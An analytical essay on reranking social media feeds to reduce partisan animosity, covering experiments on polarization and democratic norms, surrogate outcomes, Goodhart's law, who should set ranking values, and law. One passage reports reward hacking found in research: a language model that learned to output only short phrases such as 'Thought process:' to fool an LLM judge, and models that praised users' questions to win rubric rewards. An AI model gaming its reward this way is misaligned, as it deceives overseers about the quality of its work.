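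Jacobs and Wallach also include consequential validity, which concerns the effects of using a measure. A platform that penalised anger would show people fewer posts about some real abuses of power, and users would change how they write in response to the penalty. A score could therefore predict readers' feelings very well in a ten-day experiment and still be a bad choice for permanent use in a feed.

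### Warmer feelings, unchanged norms

Two groups of researchers tested whether people who come to dislike the other party less also become more committed to democracy. They changed people's feelings toward the other party and then asked them about democracy.

Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023), in *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?*, ran five experiments with 12,341 people in total. In the first four, participants played three rounds of a game with money. In each round, they were led to believe that a supporter of the other party had either trusted them with a large share of the money or sent them nothing. Being trusted with the money made people much warmer towards the other party and more comfortable with the idea of mixing with its members.

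The generous version of the game did not change participants' support for democratic norms, their estimates of unemployment and Covid deaths, or their loyalty to legislators from their own party. In two of the experiments, participants also saw how their own member of Congress had voted, and the generous version did not change their reactions to those votes. A fifth experiment replaced the game with corrections of false beliefs about the other party and a reflection on a friend who belonged to it, but support for democratic norms still did not change.

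Broockman and colleagues had expected this. They argue that people making a concrete political judgement, such as whether to back a particular legislator, have more relevant things to consider than a general dislike of the other side. Dislike may influence answers to vague survey questions mainly because those questions give people nothing else to base an answer on.

*Interventions reducing affective polarization do not necessarily improve anti-democratic attitudes* (Voelkel, Chu and colleagues, 2022) tested milder treatments in three studies with 8,385 people. Some participants described a person they liked from the other party. Some learned that they had misjudged the other side's policy views. Others watched a video about the friendship between Joe Biden and the Republican senator John McCain, while a control group watched one about the history of neckties. Warmth toward the other side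 rose by about 2 to 4 degrees, but support for undemocratic candidates, for suppressing the other side's votes and for violence did not detectably fall.

These treatments are especially relevant because they changed feelings by about as much as the feed on X did. But the studies could still have missed small effects. If the 4,023 people in the largest study were split evenly, and their answers varied as much as in the megastudy, the study could reliably detect a change of about 2 points out of 100 in support for undemocratic practices. If each degree of warmth reduces that support by a quarter of a point, a gain of 3 degrees would reduce it by 0.75 points, which the study would probably miss. A feed that warmed people by 2 degrees would reduce it by half a point.

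### What moved together across 25 treatments

The megastudy is a broader test because its 25 treatments worked in many different ways. Twenty-three of them significantly reduced partisan animosity, by 5 points on average and by more than 10 at best. The most effective was a video of people with opposing politics getting along well. Only six treatments reduced support for undemocratic practices, and five reduced support for partisan violence.

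For each of the other seven attitudes, Voelkel and colleagues calculated how strongly the treatments' effects on that attitude correlated with their effects on animosity. A correlation of 1 would mean that treatments that reduced animosity more also reduced the other attitude more, in an exact linear relationship.

| Attitude | Treatments that significantly reduced it | Correlation with effect on animosity |
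|---|---|---|
| Social distrust | 11 | 0.73 |
| Social distance | 12 | 0.71 |
| Opposition to bipartisanship | 6 | 0.60 |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | 6 | 0.56 |
| Biased evaluation of politicized facts | 5 | 0.45 |
| Support for undemocratic practices | 6 | 0.25 |
| Support for partisan violence | 5 | −0.02 |

Experts hadn't expected the results in the last two rows. The team asked 98 academics and 51 practitioners to forecast the treatments' effects, and the forecasts implied correlations of around 0.5 for both practices and violence.

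The correlations are imprecise. With 25 treatments, a rough 95% interval around the 0.25 runs from −0.16 to 0.59. Each treatment group had only about a thousand people, and random error in the estimated effects tends to pull correlations towards zero. The true link between animosity and undemocratic practices could therefore be moderate. There is little sign that violence is linked to the other seven attitudes. Its correlations with them average almost exactly zero, which is a good reason not to include it in a single total with them.

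Three treatments reduced animosity but increased support for undemocratic practices. One told participants that most Democrats and Republicans belong to an "exhausted majority" tired of political conflict. It cut animosity by 10.2 points, the second-largest effect in the study, so a team that measured only animosity would have judged it a success. Another treatment warned people about the collapse of democracy. It reduced support for undemocratic practices by 4.7 points but raised support for partisan violence by 2.3 points, mostly among the most conservative Republicans.

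The evidence most favorable to the score concerns support for undemocratic candidates. Six treatments reduced that support, and four of them were the four that reduced animosity most. This makes sense, because rejecting an undemocratic candidate from one's own party often means letting the other party win, which is easier to accept if one doesn't hate the other party. But each of those four treatments cut animosity by at least 9 points, so a feed that cuts it by 2 may not do enough to reduce support for undemocratic candidates. The two treatments that reduced that support most also seem to have worked mainly through something other than reduced animosity. One of them corrected people's exaggerated ideas of how undemocratic the other side was.

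The effects also faded. Among treatments that had worked at first, about 32% of the effect on animosity remained after two weeks, along with 42% of the effect on support for undemocratic candidates and 7% of the effect on support for undemocratic practices.

### The case that dislike does matter

Dislike of the other side may plausibly erode democratic norms. *How Affective Polarization Undermines Support for Democratic Norms* (Kingzette, Druckman and colleagues, 2021) proposes two reasons, which Kokkonen and Harteveld describe. The first is that people who dislike the other side see it as more threatening, so they find it harder to grant it rights or accept losing to it. The second is that they come to use democratic norms for partisan advantage. Supporters of the party in power want fewer limits on their leaders, while opposition supporters stress checks and balances.

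The survey evidence fits the idea that partisans use democratic norms as weapons. During Trump's presidency, Republicans who disliked the other side more were more willing to stop some peaceful protests, while Democrats who did so were less willing. If dislike caused these differences, a feed that reduced it might have made Republicans more tolerant of protest and Democrats less tolerant. Druckman and colleagues report that when researchers added data from the Biden years, the overall link between dislike and opposition to democratic norms was statistically significant but very small.

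Other surveys find even less consistency. *Uncommon and nonpartisan* (Holliday, Iyengar and colleagues, 2024) divided Americans into three groups by how polarized their feelings were. The most polarized third were the most likely to favour censoring the other side. But the least polarized third were the most likely to support cutting the number of polling stations in the other party's areas, and showed the most support for political violence. The differences were small, but they suggest that less polarized people aren't necessarily more committed to democracy.

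The strongest evidence on the other side comes from a survey experiment with about 18,000 people in nine democracies. A third read that supporters of their favourite and least-liked parties have a lot in common, and then had to name three similarities. The University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?* reports that this warmed feelings by 3 to 10 degrees and made people less willing to discriminate against opponents and more supportive of democratic principles. Lars Erik Berntzen, one of the researchers, concludes that too much polarization is dangerous.

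The results are more mixed than that conclusion suggests. Across the nine countries, support rose for the other party's right to stand in elections and for everyone's right to vote, but tolerance of rule-breaking by politicians and support for aggression didn't change. In Italy, people became warmer towards their opponents but less democratic on several questions. In Brazil, warmth hardly changed, but support for undemocratic norms fell slightly. That suggests the exercise can affect democratic attitudes without first making people warmer towards their opponents, so we can't attribute all of the improvement elsewhere to warmth.

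The exercise had little effect in the United States. Americans' warmth rose by about 3 degrees, which was not quite statistically significant, so the American part of the experiment provides little evidence either way. This particular exercise may simply have been weak for Americans. Berntzen suggests instead that polarization there may have become too high to reduce in an experiment, but the megastudy reduced it with 23 different treatments.

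There may also be a real difference between countries. Kokkonen and Harteveld note that the least-liked party in Europe is often a small radical-right party, such as Alternative for Germany. Wanting to restrict the rights of its supporters is less drastic than wanting to restrict those of nearly half the electorate, as in the United States, so European attitudes may be easier to change. All the feed experiments described here took place in the United States, where the evidence for a link is weakest.

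One objection is that the experiments are too short. In Scientific American's *Making Friends with Political Opponents Doesn't Improve Support for Democracy*, the psychologist Peter Coleman says that "eight-minute interventions aren't going to move the needle" for people deep into partisan violence. This is a fair point, but a feed repeats its treatment every day, and Voelkel and colleagues name feed algorithms as a promising way to produce lasting effects. However, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge changed people's feeds for months without producing a detectable fall in support for violence.

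Perhaps protecting elections is too narrow a goal. Druckman and colleagues distinguish attacks on democracy from the everyday work of governing, which requires compromise and some agreement about facts. People who strongly dislike the other party are more likely to believe false claims that make their own side look good, and tend to trust the government only when their own party runs it. The megastudy supports a causal link between animosity and both willingness to compromise and agreement about facts, although Broockman and colleagues found neither link. On balance, a feed that reduces animosity is more likely to help a legislature agree on a budget than to stop a president from ignoring an election result.

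### When a stand-in can be trusted

Medical researchers know this problem well, because trials that wait for patients to die are slow. They would rather measure a surrogate, such as blood pressure, that responds sooner. In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice gave a condition under which a surrogate is safe. Let T be the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the outcome that matters. The main requirement is

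P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S)

Once we know the surrogate, knowing which treatment a person received must not improve our prediction of the outcome. The treatment's whole effect on the outcome has to pass through the surrogate. The surrogate also has to predict the outcome.

Two heart drugs improved a surrogate measure but increased deaths. After a heart attack, patients with certain irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress those heartbeats. But the drugs killed people in another way. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

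The societal objective function uses the construct score as a surrogate for readers' animosity, and animosity as a surrogate for harm to democracy. A feed could improve on both measures and still do more harm to democracy, as in the following example with invented numbers. Each hostile post in a reader's feed adds 0.08 degrees of animosity and 0.02 points of support for undemocratic practices. A calm proposal to close the other side's polling stations adds no animosity, but it adds 0.2 points of support for undemocratic practices because it sounds reasonable. Reranking removes most of the hostile posts, and some of the calm proposals take their places.

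| Per 100 political posts | Engagement feed | Reranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts | 30 | 5 |
| Calm undemocratic proposals | 5 | 10 |
| Other posts | 65 | 85 |
| Animosity added, in degrees | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Support for undemocratic practices added, in points | 1.6 | 2.1 |

Animosity falls by 2 degrees, about as much as on X, while support for undemocratic practices rises by half a point. Prentice's condition fails because two readers with equal animosity will differ in their support if they used different feeds. Ordinary data from one feed would not reveal this. If the number of calm proposals varies little within a feed, readers who see more hostile posts end up with both more animosity and more support for undemocratic practices, so animosity looks like an excellent surrogate for that support.

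The result depends on what fills the 25 empty places. Removing the hostile posts reduces support by 0.5 points, and each additional calm proposal adds 0.2, so the feed does net harm if more than 2.5 of the 25 replacements are calm proposals. If the replacements had the same mix as the remaining posts, about 1.8 of them would be calm proposals, and support would fall slightly. But a formula that subtracts a penalty from engagement doesn't guarantee the same mix. In the earlier ranking example, such a formula put the polling-station post at the top for a range of penalties.

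Positive correlations along a chain don't guarantee a positive correlation between its ends either. If the two correlations in a chain are positive numbers a and b, the correlation between the ends is certain to be positive only when a² + b² is greater than 1. In the megastudy, effects on animosity correlated at 0.56 with effects on support for undemocratic candidates, and those correlated at 0.75 with effects on support for undemocratic practices. The squares add up to 0.88, so the correlation between effects on animosity and effects on support for undemocratic practices could in principle have been negative, though it was 0.25.

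Combining several surrogates is safer. In *The Surrogate Index*, a 2019 working paper, the economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and Guido Imbens and the statistician Hyunseung Kang use older data to predict a long-term outcome from many short-term ones:

index = E(Y | S₁, S₂, …, Sₖ)

They then compare the average index in the treatment and control groups of a new experiment. For a job-training programme in California, the first six quarters of data were enough to estimate quite well the effect on employment over nine years.

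The method assumes that the treatment affects the outcome only through the short-term measures, and that the relationship between those measures and the outcome is the same in the old data and the new experiment. For feeds, an index could combine the thermometer with questions about undemocratic candidates, undemocratic practices and violence, and would have revealed the failure in the invented example. But researchers would have to estimate the weights from data on both the attitudes and the later harm. For jobs, they have such data on thousands of workers whose careers are known. Few democracies have broken down while researchers were tracking their citizens' attitudes, and those that did may have little in common with the United States.

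Adding up eight ratings with equal weights is not a surrogate index, because nobody estimated the weights from an outcome.

### When the score becomes a target

So far, the posts have stayed the same while the ranking changed. But according to Goodhart's law, a statistical relationship that held while people only observed it tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. The British economist Charles Goodhart was writing about monetary policy in 1975, but researchers have since measured the effect in language models.

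*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, 2022) examines when optimising for a reward goes wrong. The researchers used one large reward model in place of human judgement and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of answers, optimised a language model's answers against the smaller models, and checked the results with the large one.

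At first both scores rose. With more optimisation, the small model's score went on rising while the large model's score levelled off and then fell. In the simplest method, the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one that the small model scores highest. The true gain then follows

R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain is greatest at d = α / 2β, and is back to zero at twice that distance. Selection moves answers away from the usual ones quite slowly, with d at about 1.4 for the best of 16 answers and 2.4 for the best of 1,000. Larger reward models and more training data delayed the decline.

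Written criteria don't prevent this. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models acting as judges often marked an answer as correct when it consisted only of a colon or a phrase such as "Thought process:". The researchers had noticed the flaw when a training run collapsed. The model being trained had stopped solving the problems and was producing only short opening phrases, which were enough to earn the reward.

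Rubrics have similar weaknesses. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes models that learned to open by praising the user's question or to comment on how good their own answer was. The team added a rubric to penalise this. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces over-optimisation to the top of the scale, where a reward does not reliably distinguish excellent answers from very good ones. To address this, the team writes rubrics that compare strong answers with one another.

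All of these results concern language models, mostly on tasks such as mathematics or answering users' questions. Nobody seems to have trained a model on the anti-democratic attitudes score, so there is no measured curve for it, but it would be surprising if the score didn't have the same problem.

The evidence is thinner for feeds. A feed that reorders existing posts, rather than writing new ones, puts only mild pressure on the score. Errors make the ranking less effective but don't usually reverse it. In a simple bell-curve model with the 0.75 correlation between GPT-4 and the coders, posts that GPT-4 places two standard deviations below average would still be about one and a half below average in the coders' view.

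Authors can apply much more pressure, because they can write new posts. The author of the "traitors" post might try this instead:

"We used to have our Republican neighbours over for dinner. My daughter asked why we stopped. I told her that sooner or later people show you who they are."

The post contains no name-calling or exaggeration. Under the original codebook, it would score 8 or slightly more, compared with 17 to 21 for the "traitors" post. On the yes-or-no questions, it would probably get two yeses, for social distance and partisan animosity, well below the cut-off of four. Yet it could leave a Democratic reader colder towards Republicans than the insult would, because it is harder to dismiss.

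An author could also use cruder methods, such as putting the insult in a picture or spreading an accusation over several posts. Irony and code words might also work for a while. Under the field study's rule, an author whose post had exactly four yeses would need to remove only one.

There is some evidence that authors change their tone and wording in response to ranking and filtering. In 2021, Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz reported in the Wall Street Journal on internal Facebook research into a 2018 change that gave comments and reshares more weight in the feed. A Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an even balance of positive and negative to 80% negative. TikTok users write "unalive" instead of "kill" to avoid the platform's filters. It is only an expectation, though, that authors would stay hostile while avoiding a high score on this particular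 measure. The experiments on X couldn't test this because authors didn't know anyone was scoring their posts.

Authors' attempts to lower their scores might not do much harm. A language-model rater is harder to fool than a list of banned words because it evaluates meaning, and a platform can change the prompt in an afternoon. Some of the adaptation would even be an improvement. If insults make readers colder toward the other party, an author who gives them up to keep an audience has done what the platform wanted, whatever the motive. The score fails only if whatever replaces the insults does as much damage, and a platform would discover this only by continuing to ask readers how they feel about the other party.

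## Who chooses the values and how they are weighed

Even if a platform kept asking its readers how they felt, and found a score that predicted their answers almost perfectly, someone would still have to decide whether warmer feelings between the parties are worth having and how many engaging posts the platform should give up for them, because no experiment can settle those questions.

A societal objective function leaves four decisions open: which construct to use, how to turn it into instructions for a rater, how much weight (λ) to give the result, and who may change any of these later. Technical details of the first two can affect which values users are offered. To assemble the values for Alexandria, Kolluri and colleagues started with 145 from six published frameworks. They dropped those that a rater can't recognise in a single post, including "diversity of content", which is a property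 of a whole feed. That left 111. They then merged values whose ratings correlated at 0.6 or more across a sample of posts, keeping the one that came first in the list, and ended up with 78. A different cut-off or list order would have produced a different set.

What to call the target is also a choice. The field study on X began as a preprint about "antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity", but the title of the published version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, mentions only the animosity. That term better describes most of the posts the rule moved. It is also a milder label for the people who wrote them, who may admit to being hostile but are unlikely to accept being called antidemocratic.

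### An angry post that is true

Imagine that a Democrat writes this the day after a court ruling:

"A judge just ruled that Republican officials here broke election law. They threw out 1,400 valid ballots and stole this seat. They're crooks, and no Democrat should work with them on anything until they're gone!"

We assume that every factual claim in it is correct. The table gives the likely answers to the eight yes-or-no questions that Piccardi and colleagues put to GPT-3.5.

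| Does the post express… | Likely answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | Yes | It calls Republican officials crooks |
| Support for undemocratic practices | Unclear | The prompt's examples include challenging the legitimacy of election results |
| Support for partisan violence | No | It threatens nobody |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | No | It backs no candidate |
| Opposition to bipartisanship | Yes | It tells Democrats not to work with them |
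| Social distrust | Probably no | It distrusts certain officials, not people in general |
| Social distance | Yes | The prompt mentions terms that increase distrust or hate |
| Biased evaluation of facts | Yes | The prompt mentions taking a political stance on a controversial issue |

Four or five "yes" answers are enough to reach the cut-off, and under the field study's penalty most readers would never have seen the post. Northeastern University quotes co-author Chenyan Jia as saying that the team removed nothing because of possible censorship concerns. But for the person who wrote the post, a penalty that large would be almost the same as removal.

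The accusation could still reach the public if its author worded it more calmly. "A judge ruled that Republican officials here broke election law by rejecting 1,400 valid ballots" would probably get one yes at most. That wording works well enough for a news agency, but less well for the people whose ballots were rejected. They have good reason to be angry, and they need other people to be angry too if they want a crowd outside the courthouse.

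The score also doesn't depend on whether the accusation is true. GPT-3.5 received only the post's text, so it would have given the same answers if no judge had made such a ruling. The feed would rank a calmly worded lie about stolen ballots above this post.

Bernstein and colleagues raise a related worry about groups with little power. They cite the philosopher Nancy Fraser, who argued that such groups lack equal access to the main public debate and need their own spaces, called counterpublics, to gather and find their voice. Engagement ranking can help by connecting like-minded people, but it also makes them easier to harass. A penalty on hostile language might reduce the harassment, but it would also apply to posts in which a group describes what others have done to it.

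### Whether the two parties come out even

GPT-3.5 classified more of the political posts in Republicans' feeds as AAPA (34.25%) than in Democrats' feeds (28.54%). We can't tell from these figures whose posts the rule would demote most, because a Republican's feed can contain posts by Democrats.

Fairly small errors could produce the whole gap. Suppose the true share was 28.54% in both parties' feeds, and the rater caught all of those posts. If it also wrongly flagged 8% of the harmless political posts in Republicans' feeds and none in Democrats', it would produce the published figures. Errors in the other direction could just as easily hide a larger gap.

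A platform that feared accusations of bias might want to equalise the two shares, which would mean exempting about one in six of the flagged posts in Republicans' feeds. This would be a correction if those posts were flagged by mistake. If they really are hostile, the platform would be demoting an insult in a Democrat's feed and leaving an equally nasty one in a Republican's. The same rule can produce the same result for both parties only if their feeds are equally hostile, and nobody knows whether they are without reliable human labels.

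Even a rater that made no mistakes could favour one side. Suppose that in one year officials of one party break election law in ten counties, officials of the other party do so in one, and each case leads to 100 angry, accurate posts. A rule that applies equally to both parties would demote 1,000 posts about the first party and 100 about the second, giving more protection to the party that broke the law more often.

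Piccardi and colleagues describe their approach as bipartisan because its effect on readers' feelings didn't differ significantly by party. That result doesn't show whose posts lose their audience. The study also had only 425 Republicans, roughly a hundred in each of its four groups, so it could have missed a considerable difference between the parties in the effect on readers.

### The reply that every feed already has values

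Bernstein and colleagues answer the general objection by arguing that no feed is neutral. Whoever builds a ranking has to decide which posts count as good, and engagement ranking favours values centred on the individual user. The accusation has to appear somewhere in the feed, and ranking it by predicted replies is also a choice.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* provides some evidence for this. The researchers added up how strongly the posts in people's X feeds expressed each of 19 values, giving more weight to posts near the top. Values centred on the individual averaged 4.14, compared with 1.55 for socially focused ones, and pleasure and novelty scored highest. The researchers had no unranked feed for comparison, so part of this pattern may reflect what people post.

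The reply seems right to me, but it only shows that somebody has to choose, not that any particular choice is good.

The second part of the reply is that a platform should weigh several values against one another. Bernstein and colleagues want designers to ask what a feed might damage by reducing partisan animosity, and Stanford HAI's article on their proposal asks when a platform should amplify speech that increases it. For the accusation, one could shrink the penalty according to the probability p that the claim is true:

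S = E − λ · c · (1 − p)

Here E is the engagement score and c is the number of yeses. A post with five yeses loses only as much as a post with half a yes when p = 0.9, and as much as a post with four when p = 0.2.

The value of p is hard to determine. A court ruling would supply it, but most accusations circulate before any court has ruled, and the two parties will disagree about p. The formula is also too lenient, since a post that makes a true claim about a few officials would get a smaller penalty for also insulting every Republican.

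### Leaving it to the platform

The platform is the obvious candidate to choose and weigh the values, since it already sets all the other ranking weights. It can rank every available post, test changes on millions of people, and apply them to users who never open a settings page.

Platforms answer to their owners, and Bernstein and colleagues ask whether a single chief executive should have this much control over public debate. Meta, for example, changed its policy on political content twice without giving users a vote. In February 2024 it announced that Instagram and Threads would stop proactively recommending political content from accounts that people didn't follow. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of the shareholder votes, announced that such content was coming back.

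The earlier policy also shows that removing politics from a feed is an easy way to get a good score. Such a feed contains almost no anti-democratic posts, and it would fit TikTok's ambition, quoted by Bernstein and colleagues, to be "the last happy corner of the internet". It would also hide the ruling about the ballots and the calm version of the post.

Commercial interests also affect how platforms weigh values. Facebook's experience with posts that users considered "bad for the world" suggests that a platform will penalise harm only up to the point where people start visiting less, and there is no reason why that point should be right for a democracy.

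### Letting users set the weights

If nobody can be trusted to choose for everyone, perhaps people should choose for themselves. Two studies by overlapping teams tested this on X.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which arranges 19 values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones, such as achievement and caring, on opposite sides. GPT-4o rates how strongly a post expresses each value on a scale from 0 to 6, and users choose how much weight each value gets. GPT-4o's ratings differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, slightly less than a typical individual annotator's (1.07).

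The first experiment tested whether people could recognise a feed ranked by a value they held. Each of 141 Americans saw four pairs of feeds made from their own X posts. One feed in each pair kept X's order, and the other put first the posts that best expressed a value the person had rated highly in a questionnaire. Participants identified the value-ranked feed 76.1% of the time. Accuracy was 89.7% for caring but no better than chance for avoiding upsetting other people (47.1%).

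In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who moved one slider later recognised their feed 72.6% of the time, but those who moved several did so only 61.5% of the time. Guessing gives 50%, so 61.5% is what we'd expect if people recognised their feed in 23% of the trials and guessed in the rest. Moving several sliders therefore gave people only weak control over their feed.

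More encouragingly, among the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, the weights they chose correlated with their personal values at 0.39 on average. Their new feeds gained much more content about other people's welfare than about status and success (4.47 against 1.27 on the strength measure). But this was a single session in a study about values, with sliders labelled "Caring" and "Equality", and people might choose differently at home after a long day.

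Kolluri and colleagues tested whether it helps to give people more values to choose from. They first interviewed 12 people who had tried Alexandria both with one framework's values and with the full library, and ten preferred the full library. In a separate experiment, 257 people adjusted their X feeds for ten minutes. Of these, 44 could choose from all 78 values, and each of the others could choose only from the values in one of the six frameworks.

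People with the full library used nearly half of it on average, and 31.8% of them used even the least popular value, "committing". People with the full library and people with a single framework both wanted more cheerful, useful and imaginative posts and less spam. When people with a single framework said a value was missing, 55 of their 84 answers named something in the full library. Some wishes remained unmet, such as more posts about getting rich or about queer identity.

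When equality appeared on a short list of values, people gave it an average weight of 0.50, but in the full library its weight was 0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that users replaced it with more specific values, such as compassion and broad-mindedness. Users may also have simply preferred more enjoyable options. Either way, the weight people give a value depends heavily on which other values are offered, so whoever chooses the list keeps a good deal of influence.

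Neither study included the anti-democratic attitudes score or measured polarization, so we don't know how many people would choose to penalise hostile posts. The survey by Milli and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that many would. Ranking tweets by what readers said they wanted reduced angry and hostile content overall, but mainly by removing attacks on the reader's own side, which could reinforce echo chambers. This seems to me the biggest weakness of user choice, because the case for a societal objective rests on harm to other people, and a person who enjoys attacks on Republicans suffers very little of that harm.

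Kolluri and colleagues also warn that ranking feeds by values could create filter bubbles, because values correlate with political views. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* suggests limiting how far any user can move a value's weight from what is typical in the population. This would keep people from muting an opposing value entirely, but someone would have to set the limit, most likely the platform again.

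According to Stanford HAI's article, very few users change default settings, so someone has to decide what the sliders' defaults should be.

### Feeds from third parties

A third option is for outside organisations to do the ranking, as Bluesky already allows. A newspaper, a church or a civil-rights group could publish its own codebook, and users could subscribe to the one they trust without adjusting 78 weights. If the civil-rights group thought that accurate accusations deserved no penalty, its subscribers would see them. Kolluri and colleagues imagine such a "marketplace of values", but leave open whether a committee should vet each contribution or whether any contribution that follows some basic rules should be accepted.

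Competition would keep any one organisation from deciding for everybody, but it wouldn't guarantee good codebooks. A political party could offer a feed that penalises hostility only towards itself. Third parties also depend on the platform's cooperation, and on X they would be limited to browser extensions like those in the field experiments. Alexandria sends users' posts to OpenAI for rating, which not everyone will want. Because users have to subscribe, the people with the most hostile feeds may never switch from the default.

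### Asking the public

In at least one case, members of the public have written criteria for an AI system. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. The participants used Polis, a website where people post short statements and vote on one another's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

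Polis groups people by how they vote, and here it found two groups. The organisers kept statements with broad support in both, merged duplicates and rewrote the remaining statements as principles. About half of the ideas in these principles overlapped with those Anthropic had written for its own model. Anthropic then trained one small model on the public's principles and another on its own. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias.

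Ordinary people can produce criteria that work, and a platform could defend such criteria more easily than a chief executive's preferences. But the organisers still chose the question and the sample, and decided which statements to merge. The participants also voted without discussing anything, so the process was closer to an elaborate poll than to deliberation. A citizens' assembly, where people meet, hear experts and argue, would add the missing discussion but cost much more per person.

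For a feed, the larger problem is how to handle disagreements. The organisers left out statements that divided the two groups, such as one about giving priority to marginalised communities. A chatbot can do without a rule on that, but a feed has to place the accusation about the ballots somewhere. If the public can't agree on a rule for it, the existing ranking determines its position.

### What the law allows

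In the United States, the main decision is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about Texas and Florida laws that restricted how large platforms moderate content. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to lower courts, but the majority treated a platform's choices about its main feed as protected expression when the platform applies its own content standards, and said a state may not interfere to advance "its own vision of ideological balance". A law that required X to adopt a codebook of democratic values, or prohibited it from doing so, would therefore probably be struck down.

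The opinion does not decide whether feeds that respond only to users' behaviour are protected, so a feed that penalises anti-democratic posts has a clearer claim to protection than one that ranks purely by engagement. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether any human makes an expressive choice when a company tells a large language model to remove "hateful" content and leaves the model to determine what that means. A detailed codebook would make it easier to conclude that a human had made that choice.

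Officials can also apply pressure without passing a law. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may try to persuade private companies to suppress speech but may not coerce them into doing so on the government's behalf. Officials can also press companies not to restrict speech. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into what it called tech censorship, which covered platforms that limit the reach of users' posts. A company might hesitate to adopt a new demotion rule during such an inquiry.

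The European Union gives public authorities a larger role. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess every year whether their services create systemic risks, including foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and elections. They must then take reasonable and proportionate measures to reduce those risks, which may include changing their recommendation algorithms. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

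The Act doesn't specify which constructs to use or how to weigh them, and it also requires platforms to consider freedom of expression. A platform could use a societal objective function to address the risk to civic discourse, or it could choose another method. All platforms except small ones must explain the main parameters of their recommendations, and the largest must offer at least one version that isn't based on profiling the user. If a platform demotes a post for breaking its terms, it generally has to tell the author why. That last rule may apply to a ranking penalty only if the platform writes the codebook into its terms, rather than treating it as one more ranking signal.

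The advantage of setting these values by law is that voters can replace lawmakers and courts can review what they do. The weakness is that a phrase like "civic discourse" is vague. A regulator that can fine a company for harming civic discourse has some influence over what people read, even if the regulator never mentions any particular post.

### When a government writes the codebook

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require companies to promote mainstream values and spread what officials call "positive energy". Democracy is officially one of the country's twelve "core socialist values", so a Chinese platform could penalise calls for competitive elections and describe this as defending democracy.

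A government with such aims could use the prompts from the field study almost unchanged. The prompt for undemocratic practices includes the examples "attacking the independence of the judiciary" and "challenging the legitimacy of election results". A truthful post saying that an election was rigged fits the second description. If the ruling party has filled the courts with loyalists, criticism of the judges could be made to fit the first. The language model cannot tell from the post alone whether the person who wrote it is attacking or defending democracy.

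The method is also hard to notice, and most participants in the field study were unaware of it. This helped the researchers, but it would help a censor too. An author whose post has dropped 150 places may just think that nobody was interested, whereas deleting the post would anger them and give them proof.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* mentions two defences. Users could rerank their feeds privately on their own devices, and outsiders could apply the same kind of value ratings to a feed to detect what it is amplifying. Both would be less effective in countries where the government controls the ranking, which need them most, because that government can also ban the software. In a democracy, it is probably more useful to publish the codebook, the weight and every change to either, so that a new government can't change them secretly.

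### Beyond two parties

The field study asked Democrats about Republicans and Republicans about Democrats. In most democracies there is no single "other party", so even the feeling thermometer needs a new formula. The Vienna political scientist Markus Wagner has proposed measuring how widely a person's ratings of all the parties are spread, with larger parties counting for more:

spread = √( Σ vₚ · (rₚ − r̄)² )

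Here vₚ is party p's share of the vote, rₚ is the person's rating of that party, and r̄ is the person's average rating, weighted by vote share. The two voters below are invented.

| | Party A (40%) | Party B (30%) | Party C (20%) | Party D (10%) | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First voter | 80 | 70 | 60 | 0 | 22.9 |
| Second voter | 80 | 20 | 70 | 60 | 25.6 |

The two voters get similar results, but the first is friendly to everyone except a small party, D, while the second dislikes the main rival. If party D wants to abolish elections, the first voter's zero for it may be a sign of commitment to democracy. A rater that penalised hostility towards any party would treat both voters' posts the same way.

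Wagner's formula measures people, and no published feed experiment seems to have adapted it to score posts. The V-Dem Institute in Sweden has experts rate nearly every country on matters such as political polarization and hate speech by parties. Those ratings describe a whole country in a given year, so they can't rank posts, but they could help check whether a feed affects institutions.

Researchers have tested Schwartz's theory, which covers a broader set of values, in dozens of countries, but both experiments that used it to rank people's feeds recruited only Americans. The experimenters also warn that GPT-4o may overrepresent values that are more common in Western countries. This would be hard to detect, because there are no objectively correct labels to compare GPT-4o's labels with.

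Alexandria accidentally tests transfer in the other direction. One of its six frameworks came from a study of Weibo, a Chinese social network, and another from Reddit. Among the 42 Americans who had only the Weibo values, no value had an average weight significantly different from zero, while seven of the eight Reddit values did among the 32 who had only those. The groups were small, and the Weibo study was about tourism marketing, so nationality may not explain the difference. But defining the Weibo values clearly and using a language model to apply them, as was done with the other frameworks, did not make these users agree on them.
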